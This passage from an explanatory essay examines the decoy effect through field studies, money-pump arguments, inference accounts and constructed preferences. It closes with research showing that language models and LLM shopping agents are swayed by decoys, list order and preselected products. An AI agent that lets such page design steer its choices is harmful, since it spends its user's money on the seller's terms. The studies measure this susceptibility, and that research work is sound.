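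This explains the Kool-Aid and jelly beans better than a simple contrast between numbers and pictures, because flavours are kinds, not amounts. It doesn't explain the wheels, where the decoy gamble had no effect even though a shaded area is an amount that people can see. Brendl and colleagues allow for such cases by calling visible amounts neither necessary nor sufficient. The Economist offers differ in price, which is an amount, and in format, which is closer to a kind, so their account makes no firm prediction about these offers.

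### Evidence from real sales

The field test most like the Economist offer took place on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese platform where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. Some artists offer a decoy, a plan that costs more than another but gives the same rewards. Kato and colleagues emailed 7,584 artists who had two ordinary plans, encouraging them to add a decoy, and used 994 others as a control group. Only 4.4% of the emailed artists and 0.9% of the control group added one, so Kato and colleagues had to infer the decoy's effect from the roughly 3.5% of artists whom the email persuaded.

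Kato and colleagues report that sales rose by about 5.7% among artists with middling sales and did not change significantly among those with low or high sales. But the 5.7 is a difference in the natural logarithm of sales, which taken literally means that sales grew more than 300-fold. That is not credible as the effect of a decoy plan. It probably reflects chance, or the email may have changed how artists ran their pages in other ways. The gain also came from more subscribers, not higher spending per subscriber, whereas a decoy should move people from the cheaper plan to the more expensive one. In a separate analysis of the two ordinary plans, spending per subscriber did rise in the middle group, but the increase was barely significant (p = .049).

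Wu and Cosguner (2020), in *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, studied an online diamond retailer whose large catalogue includes many stones that are worse than others it sells. They estimated that buyers noticed a dominance relation only 11% to 25% of the time, but when they did, the better diamond sold at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate. For example, if buyers notice one time in six and the rate then rises 2.5-fold, the overall rate rises by a quarter. They estimated that the effect increased the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%. These estimates come from a statistical model of sales, not from an experiment that added and removed decoys at random. A buyer who sees that one diamond beats another at a similar price may also have learned that it is good value, which is a sensible reason to buy it.

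A much smaller effect appeared in a British supermarket chain. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers. They looked at 20 pairs of popular wines, each with a cheaper wine and one rated higher on Vivino, a wine-rating app. Because the data didn't record what was on the shelf, they inferred which wines were available from what other customers had bought in the same shop on the same day.

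When one wine of a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, its share of purchases within the pair rose by roughly 1%. That average is not an actual wine that shoppers could buy, and shops with different wines may have different customers, so even this small rise may not be entirely a decoy effect. The comparison also counts only purchases of the two main wines, so it can test IIA but not regularity.

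## What a decoy effect shows about coherent preferences

Suppose a reader, Ruth, picks web only over the bundle, but picks the bundle when print only is added as a third offer. If she chose by one fixed ranking, her first choice means that web only ranks at least as high as the bundle, because she took it when she could have had the bundle. Her second choice means the reverse. Both can hold only if she ranks the two equally. If she strictly preferred what she took each time, no fixed ranking fits her choices, wherever it places print only. This doesn't settle whether her reversal is a fault, since it might cost her money or she might have had a good reason for it.

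### Paying to go round in a circle

Philosophers use an argument called a money pump to show that inconsistent preferences can cost a person money. In one version, the publisher charges Ruth a dollar each time she swaps one subscription for another.

| What happens | What Ruth does | Her subscription | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page shows web only and the bundle | Buys web only | Web only | $59 |
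| Print only appears | Pays $66 plus a $1 fee | Bundle | $126 |
| Print only disappears | Gets $66 back, less a $1 fee | Web only | $61 |

Ruth ends with the subscription she started with and is $2 poorer. If she keeps responding this way, the publisher can take another $2 each time it adds and removes the decoy.

The argument requires a single person whose preference reverses, but Ariely's two votes came from different students. It also requires strict preferences. A student who found web only and the bundle equally good might let the presence of print only break the tie, but wouldn't pay a dollar to swap in either direction. The votes don't show how strongly anyone preferred an option. Finally, the argument requires that Ruth lack foresight. If she knew that print only would soon disappear and that she would then want her old subscription back, she could refuse the first swap. The votes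 don't show whether students would have had this foresight, because none of them faced a series of swaps.

Experiments that test the same people twice meet the first condition. Castillo's comparison of opposite decoys also suggests that a seller could run the money pump by alternating between two decoys. Switches in the predicted direction exceeded switches the other way by 4.8 or 9.7 percentage points, depending on which decoy people saw first, and 46 of the 207 participants never switched. Some people seem to reverse their preferences, but no participant had to pay to switch.

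### What a decoy could cost

Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), in *A monetary measure of the strength and robustness of the attraction effect*, estimated how much worse a deal people would accept because of a decoy. They asked 202 students in Jena to buy imaginary paint to cover a fixed area. Each bucket had a price and a picture of the area it would cover. The decoy covered the same area as the target but cost more. The students kept whatever money they didn't spend in one randomly drawn task, so the bucket with the lowest price per square metre was the right choice.

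Across 18 tasks, the target was sometimes a better deal than the competitor and sometimes a worse one. If p is the probability of choosing the target and g is its advantage in percent, the fitted curve for the average student was:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.164 + 0.020 × g

When the two buckets were equally good value (g = 0), the average student had about a 54% chance (p) of choosing the target. That chance fell to 50% only when the target was about 8% worse value than the competitor (g = −0.164 / 0.020, or about −8).

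Crosetto and Gaudeul describe this as a loss of 90 cents per choice, which is just 8% of average earnings of €11.4. But 90 cents is the gap at which the target loses its extra appeal, not the average amount that students lost. The 50% benchmark is also an assumption about what students would have chosen without a decoy, since they never faced that choice.

The 8% gap in value also depends on how hard the areas were to compare. When the options were equal in value, making the target a 10% better deal raised its share by only about five points. If the students had been twice as sensitive to value, the same 54% share would have implied a gap of 4%.

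If the decoy effect were as large for magazines as for paint, a decoy might let a seller add about $10 to the $125 bundle. A money pump would be harder to run, because without a decoy the average student is assumed to be indifferent between equally good buckets and so would pay nothing to swap back. The seller would need a second decoy that favoured the other bucket, and could then take at most about 8% in each direction.

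Decoys also have less effect when the options differ more in value. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (2017), Farmer, Warren and colleagues varied the difference between two gambles in expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. For gambles described in words, the decoy effect remained when one gamble was worth 20% more than the other but disappeared when it was worth four times as much. The prizes were only points, and participants got course credit whatever they chose. Even so, the pattern suggests that decoys mostly sway choices in which people have little to lose.

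### Learning from the menu

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers salmon or a more expensive steak, and the diner orders the salmon because he doubts that the kitchen can cook a good steak. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that serves them is probably good. Throughout, he prefers a good steak to salmon and salmon to a bad steak, and the longer menu changes only his belief about which steak he would get.

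A student might learn something similar from the $125 print price. The two-offer menu already shows that the bundle costs $125, so the print offer adds only that the publisher charges print buyers nothing extra for web access. The student might conclude that web access is worth little, which would make $59 for the web-only subscription look expensive. That would be a sensible reason to switch to the bundle for someone who had no idea what the website was worth, but a poor one for someone who knows how much they would use it, since that value doesn't depend on what other customers pay.

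Learning from the decoy would also stop the money pump. If the kitchen ran out of snails, the diner would still want the steak, because he would still believe that the cook was good. If Ruth had learned something from the print-only option, she would keep the bundle after that option disappeared, and the publisher would never collect the second dollar. Such learning could be another reason, besides habit, why the target lost so little share when the 1982 students chose again without the decoy.

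*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models a chooser who treats a dominated option as evidence for the option that beats it, the target. A decoy that people can see but can't buy should teach them just as much as one they can buy, and the model predicts that both will boost the target. Earlier experiments had found such an effect with unavailable decoys. Those results don't establish learning as the cause, though, because a sold-out option can also make the target look good by comparison.

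People may also learn about themselves from the products on offer. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Drazen Prelec, Birger Wernerfelt and Florian Zettelmeyer (1997) considered buyers who know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits them. For example, a shopper who knows that she is shorter than average, but not her size in a foreign system, can reasonably pick from the lower end of the rack if she assumes that the shop stocks what its customers need. Prelec and colleagues measured what people inferred from the available products and estimated that these inferences accounted for about two thirds of the average context effect in their experiment.

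A student who likes paper more than most people do, but can't put a price on it, might similarly infer from an expensive print-only offer that some readers care a great deal about paper, and that the bundle may be meant for people like him. But the inference is sound only if the menu reflects what readers want. Hardly anyone would want print only when the bundle costs the same, so the offer is poor evidence of demand. Students who already read magazines on paper or online also have better evidence about their own tastes than a price list gives them.

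### The decoy as evidence when judgments are noisy

Andrew Howes and colleagues (2016) argued in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that a decoy can be useful evidence even when it reveals nothing about the seller or other customers. They assumed that people can only roughly estimate each option's value, but can more reliably tell which of two options is better on a single attribute.

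Farmer and colleagues, who include Howes, explain the idea with a simple count. Suppose someone knows nothing about the values of a target T, a competitor C and a decoy D except that T is better than D. Three rankings are possible:

- T, D, C
- T, C, D
- C, T, D

Suppose a person knows only that the target, T, is better than the decoy. Three rankings of T, the decoy and the competitor, C, are then possible, and if they are equally likely, T beats C with probability two thirds. A person with only a rough idea of the values should therefore lean towards T. This account also explains why the effect fades as the gap in value between T and C grows, since a large gap would be obvious even from rough estimates.

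The calculation treats all three options as independent draws from the same source, but a decoy made by worsening the target is not independent of it. If T and C are equally likely to be better, T still has only an even chance of beating C after somebody makes a worse copy of T, because the copy was bound to be worse than T however good T was.

The print-only option is the bundle without web access at the same price, so the fact that people prefer the bundle to it is no evidence of whether the paper magazine is worth another $66. A student may well be unsure of that, as Howes and colleagues assume, but the decoy gives them no information that would help them decide. The account could still explain the students' choices as a habit. If most options that people meet in ordinary life weren't added to influence them, favoring the winner of an easy comparison may serve them well, and a seller who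 adds a decoy takes advantage of that habit.

### When the menu changes the act

Manners can also make choices depend on the menu, as with Erna and the last apple. In a similar example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. As in the decoy effect, adding an option she doesn't choose changes which of the other two she takes. But she has a consistent aim, to get as much cake as she can without looking greedy. Sen also noted that going without food counts as fasting only if food is available.

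The print-only offer might change what it means to buy the bundle. On the short menu, the buyer pays $66 more for paper, while on the long one the buyer also gets the website free. Someone who enjoys a bargain could make both choices from a single, fixed ranking: "the bundle with a free website" first, web only second, and "the bundle at an ordinary price" third.

However, this method can make any choices count as coherent. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposed a limit under which two outcomes count as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. The guest passes this test because other people may think badly of her. The student's case is weaker, since the magazine, the website and the bill are the same on both menus. It is reasonable to take some pleasure in a bargain, but that pleasure seems unlikely to be worth much of the $66. Counting the bargain as part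 of the outcome would not stop the money pump either. Ruth would still pay to get the bargain and pay again to get out of it once the print-only option had gone, although she could reply that she got what she wanted each time.

### Preferences made during the choice

All these defences assume that the chooser has settled values or aims. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) set out a different view, in which people often have no ranking until somebody asks them to choose, and then build one from whatever comparisons are at hand. If a student has never considered what a paper magazine is worth, a menu with a print-only option helps to create a preference rather than distorting one the student already had.

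This fits the finding that decoys matter most when the options are close in value, but the noisy-judgment view predicts that too. The two views differ over whether the choice has a right answer. The paint choice did, because one bucket was cheaper per square metre. For an undecided reader, there may be no fact about whether the print edition is worth an extra $66. In that case, the decoy effect shows that the reader had no stable preference, but not that the bundle was the wrong purchase.

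Participants in Castillo's gambles knew the exact prizes and odds, so learning from the decoy can't explain why some of them switched. But it is hard to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize, so the switches could come from either noisy judgment or preferences formed on the spot.

### Monkeys and language models

Parrish, Evans and Beran (2015), in *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) exhibit the decoy effect*, gave monkeys a version of the rectangle task. Adding a smaller third rectangle as a decoy made the monkeys more likely to choose whichever of the other two had the same orientation as the decoy. Ibarra and Suri (2025) gave the same kind of task to 50 people and found no reliable effect. Parrish et al. (2018) let monkeys choose which computer task to work on, with a slower version of one task as the decoy, and found no decoy effect.

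With language models, researchers can put both menus to the same chooser without the first answer affecting the second. The early results were mixed. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues offered models products that differed in price and quality. With Flan-T5, a decoy for the more expensive product lowered that product's share by 18 points, while a decoy for the cheaper product raised the cheaper product's share by 20. A decoy effect would have raised the share of whichever product the decoy was meant to help. Flan-T5 seems instead to have chosen the cheaper product more often whenever a third option appeared.

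In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) found a more consistent effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One candidate for a nursing job had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. Adding a third candidate with two and five years, respectively, made both models more likely to choose the first. Across six occupations, the only exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer.

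The models also strongly favoured certain positions or letters in the list. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders, so this bias alone can't explain the effect. A model that always picked the first candidate would choose each of three candidates a third of the time, so adding the decoy would lower the target's share. The wording is a bigger problem, because the prompt called the two skills equally important and each main candidate had nine years' experience in total. The models had to break a tie, so their choices aren't evidence that the decoy reversed a strict preference.

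More recent models and shopping agents also respond to context. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found both decoy and repulsion effects in several GPT models. Bösch (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), including Bösch, report in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that the decoy effect also occurs in such agents.

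*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a different result for Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev sorted messages and news stories into categories. Adding a category shifted the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). But a category similar to the rival took probability away from the rival and raised the odds of the right answer by about 10%. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of a decoy effect. The result doesn't rule out decoy effects when Jev chooses between products, because the added categories were similar to the rival rather than worse versions of it, and sorting messages isn't a matter of preference.

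Shopping agents' choices can also depend heavily on how a page presents the products. In *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), Jev and two similar models bought groceries, choosing between two products in each category. Without a nudge, they chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. When the shop had preselected it, they kept it at least 97.5% of the time. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), two of 17 models followed the order of the list so strongly that better customer ratings could not overcome it. If a decoy changes such a model's choices, the model may be responding to another feature of the page rather than valuing the products differently.

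Varying prices would give a better test. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, raised the price of a product with a sales message until a model chose it only half the time. Six messages that each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices were worth from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Buecheler and colleagues also warn that a model that always picks the first product will choose each one half the time when the order alternates, and so look indifferent. They didn't test decoys, but the same method could show whether a model would pay more for the target when a decoy is present, and pay to switch back when it isn't.
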